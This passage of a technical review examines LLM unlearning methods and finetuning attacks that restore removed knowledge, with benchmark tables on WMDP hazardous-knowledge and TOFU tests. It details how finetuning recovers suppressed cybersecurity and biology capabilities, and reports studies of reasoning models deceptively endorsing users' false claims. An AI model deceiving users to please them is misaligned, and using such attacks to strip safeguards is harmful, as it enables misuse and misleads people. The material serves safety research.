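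*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts a model's internal activations on text from the forget set. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent. Finetuning on four fifths of the questions brought accuracy on the remaining fifth back to 54.6 per cent.

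Deeb and Roger also checked the test on cases where they knew the right answer. They generated random names with random years of birth and ran the attack on a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on V was at most 31.2 per cent, a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Picking the best of many measurements on a small test would account for some of the excess. For the opposite case, they made sure the facts were still present by training the birthdays into a model with the second half of its layers frozen, then freezing the first half and unlearning them in the second half alone. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

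After ordinary unlearning of the random birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the three methods, not far from what guessing would produce. The model had learned these facts in a short finetuning phase, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge learned this way is superficial and easy to reverse. They warn that a benchmark built on such knowledge may overstate how well a method would remove something learned in pretraining.

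A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, exposing T might do little to expose V. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover capabilities, because it is hard to divide a skill such as coding into two parts that teach nothing about each other. Korean is hard to divide for the same reason, since almost any Korean document teaches vocabulary and grammar that help with other Korean documents.

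Multiplication might allow a partial version of the test. A tester could leave many groups of related facts, such as 7 × 8, 8 × 7 and the matching divisions, out of the attack text, and then measure accuracy only on the missing products. A model could work out some of these from the rest of the times table, so the right baseline would be the accuracy of an oracle finetuned on the same text rather than chance. A higher score from the reference-started student would be evidence that it had stored the products themselves.

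A simpler way to avoid reteaching the facts is to finetune only on harmless text. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They measure recall by extraction strength. If an answer has |y| tokens and the model needs to see the first k of them before it can complete the rest correctly, the extraction strength is

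1 − k/|y|.

A score near 1 means the model can produce almost the whole answer unaided, and a score of 0.06 means it must be given the first 94 per cent. One model with about a billion weights scored 0.033 after unlearning a tenth of the data by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. One pass of finetuning on the retain set raised its score to 0.392. An oracle trained without the forgotten authors stayed at 0.059 after the same finetuning. The finetuning text did not contain the forgotten answers, so the first model must still have had much of the information in its weights.

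### Attacks that recover nothing

When an attack fails, the cause may be the attack itself. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), the finetuning text and the number of passes over it, and ran each version on an oracle and on unlearned models. The table gives extraction strengths for the oracle and a model unlearned with RMU. All these attacks use a mixture of the forget and retain sets.

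| Optimiser and learning rate | Passes | Oracle | RMU model | What the attack did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.060 | 0.035 | – |
| AdamW, 0.000005 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.047 | Almost nothing |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | Recovered much of the information |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.611 | Recovered more |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.134 | Damaged both models |
| SGD, 0.0001 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.035 | Nothing |
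| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.597 | Recovered much of the information |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | Recovered nearly everything |

RMU looks robust at the first AdamW setting but not when the learning rate is doubled, so a tester who tried only the first setting would have reached the wrong conclusion. The highest AdamW rate also gives a low score, but there the attack has harmed the model in general. The RMU model's utility, a combined score for performance on retained material, fell from 0.581 to 0.445. Testers can detect this kind of failure by measuring the capabilities the model is meant to keep throughout the attack, as Lee and colleagues do.

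Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum, recovered nothing from any of the models, probably because its steps were too small. SGD changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so small gradients produce tiny changes. AdamW divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a typical change is comparable to the learning rate itself. The same learning rate of 0.0001 can therefore move the weights by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues report SGD only at this rate, so their result does not show that SGD is harmless at every rate. A fair comparison of optimisers needs a separate learning-rate search for each.

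The length of the attack also affects the result. After one pass at the standard rate, a model unlearned with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) scored 0.137 and the oracle scored 0.068, a small gap. After five passes the scores were 0.404 and 0.126, and after ten they were 0.820 and 0.365. By then the oracle had learned a good deal from the forget set, so the NPO model's final score reflects partly new learning and not only recovery.

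The choice of text had an even larger effect on the RMU model. One pass over the retain set left its extraction strength at 0.039, one pass over the forget set left it at 0.038, and one pass over both raised it to 0.461. The forget set may have done little partly because it is only a tenth of the data, so finetuning on it alone takes far fewer steps. But the retain set is nine times as large and did no better by itself. Attacks with a paraphrased forget set recovered nothing from this model, and an equal mixture of the two sets recovered only a little. A test that finetunes on forget data alone could therefore miss a capability that a mixed dataset would bring back.

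Because of these failures, Chen and colleagues sensibly discard an attack as uninformative unless it raises at least one unlearned model's extraction strength by at least 0.10, which leaves eight effective versions. This rule works only if the test includes a model known to be fragile, such as an unlearned model that has merely suppressed the capability. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reference-started student is such a model, and its rapid relearning shows that the attack was strong enough to bring back a hidden capability. Without that comparison, the fresh student's slow progress could have had another cause, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

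An attack that works on one unlearning method may fail on another. In their WMDP experiments, Lee and colleagues varied the format, length and topic mix of the attack text. In some attacks they also slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before finetuning. RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text, was much more susceptible to these attacks than to others. Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model, trying more learning rates and numbers of passes than usual, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by finetuning the original model.

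Lee and colleagues run every attack configuration on their own method, UNDO, which damages a suppressed model's weights and repairs them by distillation. They run only the most promising configurations on the other methods. UNDO is therefore tested at least as thoroughly as the others, which guards against the temptation to stop searching for attacks once the older methods have failed.

### Models that start from different scores

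Researchers often summarise a relearning attack by how much the score changes from before the attack to after it. This is a reasonable way to compare models that start with the same score, but it can be badly misleading if their starting scores differ.

In the extreme case, a model that forgot nearly nothing can look robust if it is judged only by how much its accuracy changes after finetuning. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model, without targeting any particular knowledge. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and finetuning on retain data then lowered it by 2.7 points, to 53.5 per cent. Their own pruning method had reduced accuracy to 42.9 per cent, and finetuning lowered that by only 1.2 points. Judged by the change alone, the noisy model is more robust than the pruned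 one.

Low starting scores also make the results harder to interpret. In Xiao and colleagues' results on the same subject, accuracy under attack rose from 31.7 to 43.3 per cent with one combination of unlearning techniques and from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent with another. The first has the smaller increase but the second has the lower final score, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The second also starts below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. About five points of its rise could therefore occur without any knowledge, if the model moved from avoiding the right answers to choosing at random.

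A model broken by unlearning can appear to have forgotten the most. The gradient-ascent model that recovered so much from harmless text had a utility of zero before finetuning, so it had lost the wanted abilities along with the unwanted ones. Its extraction strength was then 0.033, below the oracle's 0.060. Finetuning on the retain set raised its utility to 0.596 and brought back the forgotten answers. Finetuning on the forget set alone repaired less of the general damage and raised extraction strength only to 0.104. Weak recovery in a broken model may therefore mean only that the attacker has not yet repaired it.

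Testers can avoid most of these errors by reporting scores on both the forget and retain sets, before and after the attack, alongside the oracle's scores. In the oracle-matching experiment, the three models score almost the same before the attack, and the reference-started student's lead appears only once finetuning starts.

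## How practical unlearning methods compare with the oracle

Developers usually have no oracle to copy, so practical methods need another target for the model's behaviour on the forget set. The common targets lead to outputs quite unlike the oracle's.

### Three losses and where each one stops

Lee and colleagues test three methods that represent the main approaches. Each starts from the reference model's weights and adds a loss on the forget set to a loss on the retain set.

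GradDiff (gradient difference) reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

where both terms are cross-entropy losses. Minimising L makes the forget text less and less probable, and nothing stops the process, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the model gives the next token of a Korean sentence a probability of Q, the first term pushes that token's logit down with a strength of 1 − Q. The push is 0.6 when Q is 0.4 and 0.999 when Q is 0.001, so it grows as the model forgets. In oracle matching, the push would shrink to zero as Q approached the oracle's own probability.

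MaxEnt (maximising entropy) does have a stopping point, because its forget term is a KL divergence that pushes the model's predictions towards the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The retain term is again ordinary cross-entropy. On the forget set, MaxEnt amounts to oracle matching with the uniform distribution as a very crude guess at the oracle's predictions.

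RMU acts on the model's internal activations. Write h(x) for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) for the reference model's activations on the same text. The loss is

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²,

where u is a random direction, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α weights the retain term. On forget text, later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with what the model read. The outputs change as a side effect, and no term in the loss specifies what they should become.

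### NPO and the methods built to resist relearning

NPO is a widely used attempt to tame gradient ascent. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, write its loss for an unwanted answer y as

L = −(2/β) ln σ(−βr), with r = ln Q(y) − ln Q₀(y),

where Q₀ is the reference model's probability for the answer, Q is the current model's, and σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating with respect to r gives 2σ(βr), which is the strength of the push. It equals 1 at the start, when r is zero, and fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, for example, the push falls to about 0.24 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 20 nats. NPO is therefore much less likely than GradDiff to run away.

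But the loss still specifies only which answer should become unlikely, not which answers should gain the probability it loses. For example, Tang and Khanna applied NPO to a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge, trying to stop two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models from endorsing a user's false claim when the system prompt told them to be agreeable. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, NPO only halved the rate of deception, from 50.4 to 25.0 per cent. On QwQ-32B, the rate fell from 66.6 to 2.5 per cent, but when an AI judge reviewed 25 answers that a text match had flagged as deceptive, it found that 20 kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false statement.

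Other methods aim to make the forgetting last. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the unlearning loss stays low even after a small disturbance:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + δ), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The hope is that a short finetuning run, which also moves the weights only a little, will then fail to undo the unlearning. RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of the forget set, which should leave less usable structure for an attacker to build on. UNDIAL lowers the logits of the tokens to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then distills the model on the result, so the teacher is an edited version of the reference model.

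Lee and colleagues tested SAM and RepNoise as additions to MaxEnt, starting from its best settings. They tried eight values of the radius ρ for SAM, from 0.001 to 0.1, and eight combinations of loss weights for RepNoise, so neither method failed because of too little tuning.

### How far the outputs are from the oracle's

Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each basic method in each setting. The table shows results before any attack. For GradDiff in arithmetic, it uses the learning rate with the best pair of scores. For RMU in language, it uses the lowest rate tried, which harmed English the least.

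| | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

By the usual standard, MaxEnt and GradDiff do very well, since each nearly eliminates the unwanted skill and keeps most of the wanted one. RMU has a worse trade-off. At the highest learning rate tried in the language setting, it raised the English loss to 9.85, leaving the model with little ability in English.

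MaxEnt's Korean loss is close to what its target implies. A uniform guess over roughly 256,000 tokens has a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45, and the model reached 12.38. An English-trained oracle would not behave like this. It has learned that some tokens, such as commas and common English words, are far more frequent than others, and it will carry some of those expectations over to Korean text. The divergence from an oracle with distribution P to a uniform distribution over V tokens is

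KL(P‖uniform) = ln V − H(P),

where H(P) is the oracle's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is. Suppose that the oracle, reading Korean, is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens. Its entropy is then ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, and a perfect MaxEnt model is still about 5.5 nats away from it. Oracle matching brings the same quantity close to zero.

The Korean loss alone would not reveal this mismatch. During training on English, the oracle learns to give very little probability to tokens that never appear, so it may well give a Korean syllable a probability below 1 in 256,000. Its loss on Korean could therefore be higher than MaxEnt's, even though it was never trained on Korean. Measuring how closely a model resembles the oracle requires the divergence between their full distributions.

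GradDiff almost certainly overshoots. A loss of 35.13 means that the model typically gives the correct Korean token a probability of about 6 in 10 quadrillion. Ordinary training puts almost no pressure on an absent token to fall that low, because its push on the token's logit equals the token's current probability and so fades as that probability approaches zero. GradDiff's push gets stronger as the probability falls. A model with this loss has learned enough about Korean text to consistently avoid the correct token.

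Without a target, GradDiff is also sensitive to the learning rate in the arithmetic setting. At a learning rate of 0.000007, the model still answered 83 per cent of multiplication and division problems correctly, but at 0.000008 it answered only 1.5 per cent. At 0.00002 its addition score also fell, to 18 per cent, yet at 0.00003 it scored 80 per cent on addition and 28 per cent on multiplication. GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for only ten steps in this setting, which was enough to hide a skill that the reference model had acquired over 1,000 steps.

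TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, allows direct comparison with a retrained model for larger networks. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) report its "forget quality" score for Llama 2 7B. For each forgotten question, they compute the probability the model assigns to plausible wrong answers relative to the right one. They then test statistically whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the unlearned model and the oracle. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a value near zero means the two models are easy to tell apart.

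| Method, forgetting 10% of authors | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap with forgotten answers (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the true one. The oracle scores 0.41 without having seen these authors, because it has learned the general form of such answers. Gradient ascent scores too high and GradDiff far too low, and both are easy to distinguish from the oracle.

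K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues' own method, takes one or a few carefully scaled steps uphill on the forget loss:

θ_new = θ + η G⁻¹∇L_forget.

The matrix G measures how strongly each change to the weights alters the model's outputs on the retain set. For a small change δ, the resulting KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. Multiplying by G⁻¹ therefore favours directions that raise the forget loss with little effect on the retain set outputs. The method comes much closer to the oracle on this test than the others.

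Even so, a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference in one statistic, and a reader may still easily tell the two models' answers apart. In the 5 per cent version of the task, one question asked what genre an invented geology writer worked in. The oracle answered fluently that she wrote horror, while the K-FADE model, whose forget quality there was 0.87, produced a garbled string that repeated her first name.

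### What 40 and 500 steps of relearning do

In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues plot each model's wanted and unwanted capabilities before relearning and after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. In the language setting, 40 steps use at most 655,000 tokens of Korean, less than 0.07 per cent of the reference's pretraining tokens. In arithmetic, they use about 154,000 tokens, only a quarter of which are multiplication and division.

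GradDiff and MaxEnt begin with good trade-offs but lose them rapidly, and even the moderate attack restores much of the unwanted capability. SAM and RepNoise were designed to resist relearning, but they also deteriorate markedly as the attack gets stronger. So does UNDIAL, which is a form of distillation but whose student keeps the reference model's weights. Of the methods compared, only UNDO, which damages the weights before repairing them, keeps a trade-off near the oracle's after 500 steps in both settings.

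SAM's partial failure makes sense because SAM protects against weight changes within a small radius, and 500 steps at a freely chosen learning rate can move the weights well outside it. The defence slows a weak attacker somewhat, so a test that stops after a few dozen steps can overstate its robustness.

### Comparison with a retrained model on TOFU

Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for facts, because TOFU's invented authors appear nowhere else and training a true oracle takes little compute. The table shows extraction strength before and after one pass of finetuning on the forget and retain sets together, averaged over forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data. Utility is measured before this finetuning.

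| | Llama 3.2 1B: before → after | Utility | Llama 3.2 3B: before → after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.064 → 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 → 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.120 → 0.497 | 0.384 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 → 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.195 → 0.553 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.082 → 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.054 → 0.755 | 0.664 |
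| Selective Pruning | 0.124 → 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.187 → 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.068 → 0.147 | 0.499 |

The oracle's score barely changes, so it learns very little from one pass over the attack text. The large increases in the other rows must therefore come almost entirely from information that remained in the unlearned models.

Scoring close to the oracle before the attack did not predict robustness to relearning. On the 3-billion-parameter model, RMU started with slightly lower extraction strength than the oracle and slightly higher utility, so by those two measures it had worked about as well as retraining. One pass of finetuning then raised its extraction strength to 0.755, more than nine times the oracle's. NPO started further from the oracle on extraction strength, but its extraction strength rose far less.

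FRP (Forget–Retain Pruning), Chen and colleagues' own method, sets 3 per cent of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers to zero, without training the model. To choose them, it runs the model on samples of forget and retain text and records how active each input to a layer is. A weight W whose input has average activity f on forget text and r on retain text gets a forget score of roughly |W|·f/r and a retain score of |W|·r/f. A weight of 0.5 with f = 4 and r = 1 scores 2 and 0.125, which makes it a good candidate for removal. FRP ranks the weights in each row by their forget scores, subtracts a penalty for a high retain rank and adds a bonus for size, since deleting a tiny weight would change little.

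Under this attack, FRP comes closer to the oracle than any other method in the table, but its utility on the smaller model is 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the oracle. A less aggressive version with a utility of 0.494 reached 0.201 after the attack. FRP's choice of weights seems to help it resist relearning, beyond the effect of damaging the model. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of FRP and RMU and compared versions with similar utility. At a utility of about 0.52, RMU's extraction strength rose by between 0.28 and 0.49 across the three forget sets, and FRP's rose by between 0.09 and 0.16.

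However, the protection is temporary. When the forget set was 10 per cent of the authors, five passes raised the FRP model's score to 0.318 and ten raised it to 0.752, about twice the oracle's score at that point. Recovery is slower with FRP than with RMU or NPO, but FRP still fails the standard of robust unlearning because the information returns considerably faster than in the oracle.

The same methods do no better on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, where Chen and colleagues finetuned only on retain data, which is harmless text. On Zephyr 7B, RMU had cut accuracy from 44.6 to 27.0 per cent, and this finetuning brought it back to 42.4, almost the same as the original model's score after the same finetuning. FRP had removed less, leaving accuracy at 34.4 per cent, but finetuning also restored less, raising it to 37.6. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO stayed near 25 per cent throughout,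 but they also scored near 25 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on general subjects, so those models were guessing on both tests.

### Tests of many methods at once

Two other studies from 2026 tested a range of methods against finetuning, and no existing method withstood it. McKinney and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr models with K-FADE, RMU and ELM, which trains a model towards innocuous answers on the forget set. All three methods reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64 to about 30 per cent. Finetuning for 200 steps of eight sequences then restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Wikipedia text was enough to restore the RMU and ELM models. K-FADE was the most resistant to Wikipedia text, but finetuning on non-hazardous biology papers reversed the unlearning.

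They do describe a partial remedy for a developer who keeps the weights private and lets customers finetune the model through an online service. The developer can store the change that unlearning made and add it again afterwards:

θ_final = θ_finetuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_reference).

This restored part of the unlearning, and K-FADE's update transferred better than the others. The approach doesn't help when a model's weights are already public.

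Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They counted how many finetuning steps each model needed to reach 60 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, at several learning rates and with three random seeds. The unlearned models are all versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The last row shows the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which has a different base, so it is only a rough stand-in for an oracle.

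| Model | Starting accuracy | After 510 steps at 0.000001 | Steps to 60% at 0.00001 | Steps to 60% at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48% | Reached 60% at step 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 46% | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 44% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | – | Not reached in 510 (48%) | 126 |

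TAR is a defence that simulates finetuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them. It appears very effective at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy was barely above its starting point after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, accuracy reached 60 per cent in 66 steps. NPO, GradDiff and RepNoise also appear more effective at the lowest rate than at higher ones, though to a lesser degree.

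All the unlearned models with results at the highest rate, including ELM, recovered in about 20 to 66 steps. The filtered model took 126, even though it started with a higher score and so had less to recover. The difference was larger still at a rate of 0.00001. The different base model could explain part of it, and results sometimes varied by as much as 25 steps between seeds. But the direction agrees with Lee and colleagues' small-scale result, in which the models that had never learned the skill were the slowest to acquire it.

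### Newer results that partly disagree

Several recent methods do better than this record suggests. The best-controlled example is MCU, an addition to existing methods by Xiao and colleagues. It targets the minor components of a model's representations, the directions in which its activations vary relatively little. Xiao and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout unlearning, attacked each one, and compared those that had nearly the same accuracy on the forget set before the attack and similar general performance. The versions with MCU recovered less on both datasets. This shows that a method can improve robustness without merely forgetting more before the attack, but the experiment compared the same method with and without MCU, not with an oracle.

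*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method, DareU, with a retrained model. When finetuned on the forget set, the DareU model recovered forgotten TOFU answers more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but it was less resistant to relearning than the retrained model. The comparison sets every model's starting ROUGE score to zero and reports only the gain, so it does not show which model had the highest score after finetuning.

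A third result suggests the opposite. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that looks almost perfect when judged by its outputs. After unlearning 1 per cent of TOFU's authors from a 3-billion-parameter model, an AI judge scored it 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting and retention combined, against 0.83 for the next best of eight methods, PDU, and 0.64 for NPO. Both BLADE and PDU performed worse after a single pass of finetuning on the forget set.

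Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, withstood every ordinary finetuning run they tried once they made it strong enough. It rescales parts of the network and inserts layers that cancel the effect, which makes finetuning numerically unstable while leaving the outputs almost the same, but it doesn't remove any knowledge. They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast finetuning with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. SpecDef therefore guards against careless or accidental misuse better than against a determined attacker.

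None of these results shows an unlearned model that kept its weights, retained its general abilities and relearned as slowly as an oracle under a strong attack.

### What a perfect copy would change

One possible explanation for these failures is that the methods use poor targets. GradDiff overshoots, MaxEnt trains toward a uniform distribution that no oracle would produce, and RMU and NPO don't specify the replacement behaviour. If so, a method that accurately predicted the oracle's outputs would also resist relearning as the oracle does.

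Lee and colleagues trained a student that started from the reference model to match the real oracle's outputs, and it still relearned quickly. So better predictions of the oracle would not by themselves close the gap in relearning speed, though they could prevent garbled answers, overshooting and needless damage to retained skills.

Tang and Khanna's work on deception provides a second case, in models about a hundred times larger. Their target was the model's own answer to the same question without the pressure to agree, so they didn't have to guess at it. Training the model to give that answer under pressure, a form of distillation, cut the rate of endorsed falsehoods on held-out questions to 1.1 per cent on QwQ and 4.9 per cent on the DeepSeek model. Ten finetuning steps on deceptive answers brought the rates back to 65 and 83 per cent. These figures come from an automatic text match, and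 an audit lowers them somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern.

To check whether the attack had taught the models to deceive from scratch, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions those models had answered honestly. The examples induced deception on 44 and 31 per cent of these questions, so some of the deception after the attack is new learning, but much of it seems to be the old behaviour returning. Adding a term that simulated the attacker during training held the deception rates to 4 and 11 per cent after ten steps, but on QwQ this defence failed at 25 steps.

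FRP and SpecDef show that a model can be made harder to retrain without closely matching the oracle's outputs. FRP's utility is well below the oracle's, but it resists relearning better than the RMU model that matched the oracle on both scores. SpecDef makes finetuning much harder while hardly changing the outputs. Both methods act directly on the weights, whereas a loss on outputs constrains the weights only indirectly.

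## Distilling into fresh or damaged weights

The fresh student relearned at close to the oracle's speed, but its teacher was a real oracle, and a developer who already had an oracle could release that instead. The result is useful in practice only if a teacher that takes less compute to produce also works, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers.

### Replacing the oracle with a suppressed model

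Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps. The first suppresses the unwanted capability in the reference model with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU. The second trains a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The student is trained on the same mixture of text as the reference model was in pretraining, including the Korean documents or the multiplication problems, and for the same number of steps. Nobody has to sort this text, because the training targets come from the suppressed model's predictions.

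The student receives only the teacher's outputs, so any knowledge of Korean that remains in the teacher's weights can reach the student only if it affects those outputs.

In both settings and with all three teachers, the student relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than the suppressed model that had taught it. In some cases its learning curve came close to that of the model trained on filtered data. The pattern held both on average over learning rates and for the strongest attack at each step.

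RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic. The RMU teacher had lost more of the wanted skill than the other two teachers (62 per cent accuracy) and kept more of the unwanted one (6.8 per cent). Its student still resisted relearning much better than the teacher did, but much less well than the filtered model. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor trade-off between keeping wanted skills and removing unwanted ones.

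A teacher's accuracy probably understates how much suppressed knowledge it passes to the student, because accuracy counts only the teacher's answer, while the student copies the whole distribution. Suppose a teacher asked for 7 × 8 gives 54 a probability of 0.3 and 56 a probability of 0.25. It scores zero, but a student that copies these probabilities has learned that 56 is one of two likely answers, and a little finetuning could move it to the top. MaxEnt should pass on less because its target is uniform. A developer could check for this problem before distilling by measuring how highly the teacher ranks the correct answers.

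GradDiff has the opposite fault: it makes correct Korean tokens far less likely than an oracle would. Distillation probably removes most of this excess. The gradient on a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so once the student's probability falls to one in a million, the gradient is at most one millionth, however low the teacher's probability is. The student can therefore match its teacher almost perfectly without making the correct token as unlikely as the teacher does.

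The method failed outright in one informal experiment, which the researchers describe in an online discussion of the work. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by a language model, and suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. They then distilled that model into a small student, which was vulnerable to relearning. They think a model trained on filtered stories would not have been.

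This is probably because stories with trees closely resemble stories without them. A suppressed teacher might stop predicting "tree" in a story about a forest, but still give the word a high probability after "The bird built its nest in the". The student would then learn about trees from harmless sentences. Hazardous biology is probably more like the trees than like Korean, because it shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology, so the Korean result may overstate how well distillation would remove it.

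### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Starting from random weights throws away everything the reference model learned, including the skills that the developer wants to keep. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) keeps part of it. The developer first suppresses the capability, then damages a copy of the suppressed model, and finally repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged suppressed model. The damage follows the formula

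θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original weights to remove, N is random noise and β sets the scale of the noise. The noise comes from Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing random starting weights whose range depends on the size of each layer. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy becomes a fresh student.

Lee and colleagues mostly used β = 0.1, which makes the noise a minor part of the damage. In their language model, a typical large layer connects 320 units to 1,280, and Xavier noise for such a layer lies between about −0.061 and 0.061. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes

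0.4 × 0.05 + 0.06 × N = 0.020 ± 0.004 at most.

With α = 0.6, UNDO shrinks all the weights to 40 per cent of their size and adds a little noise, which leaves much of their relative pattern in place. It does not randomise 60 per cent of them. With β = 0, only the scale of the weights changes.

The repair step runs until the student recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has trained on the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds. More damage consistently made the model harder to retrain on the unwanted skill and lengthened the repair. In the language setting, even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning, while in arithmetic, slowing it noticeably took about 0.55 or more.

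A second set of runs varied β from 0.05 to 1. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, except at α = 0.1, where standard Xavier noise could help. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also be effective. The method seems to depend on damage that is large and affects the whole network, so that distillation has to rebuild much of it. In informal tests, adding the noise in a single round allowed faster repair than adding it in several, for the same robustness.

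In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee describes enough damage as necessary for robust unlearning but not sufficient. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it was trained and the capability being removed, so a value of α that works for Korean in a small model may not work in other cases. A developer would still have to attack each repaired model to test whether the unlearning is robust.

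Damaging every weight equally is also wasteful if only some of them matter for the unwanted skill. The researchers consider targeted damage a promising way to reduce this waste. The pruning method FRP already selects which weights to prune, but it doesn't repair the model afterwards, which may be one reason the model loses utility. Targeting should be easier for isolated facts than for a broad ability such as deception, which one of the researchers expects to depend on several overlapping skills.

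### What UNDO costs

Lee and colleagues summarise the benefit as

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is a model's performance on the unwanted capability under attack. A score of 0 means that UNDO did no better than suppression alone, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as training on filtered data. Suppose that an attack brings a suppressed model to 80 per cent accuracy, the filtered model to 50 and the UNDO model to 65. The score is (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5. This number depends on the length of the attack, since a long enough attack brings all three models towards the same accuracy.

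Their measure of cost is

compute = S_UNDO / S_filtered,

where S is the number of training steps. This makes UNDO easy to compare across values of α, but steps are a poor measure of computation when two runs use different amounts of text per step, or when one run needs a teacher.

Lee and colleagues report that at α = 0.6, recovery took about 20 per cent of the pretraining corpus in arithmetic and about 35 per cent in language. In arithmetic, pretraining and distillation used the same batch size, so UNDO needed about 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for pretraining, and at most about 20 million tokens.

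The 35 per cent figure for language is ambiguous because it could refer to tokens or to training steps. If it is a share of the reference model's 2-billion-token corpus, UNDO processed 700 million tokens. The filtered model trained on only the English half of that corpus, so UNDO would have processed 70 per cent as much text as the retraining it is meant to replace. If the figure is instead a ratio of steps, as in the graph that Lee and colleagues cite for it, the share is 21 per cent (0.35 × 240/400), because their distillation settings use 240 sequences per step, against 400 in pretraining.

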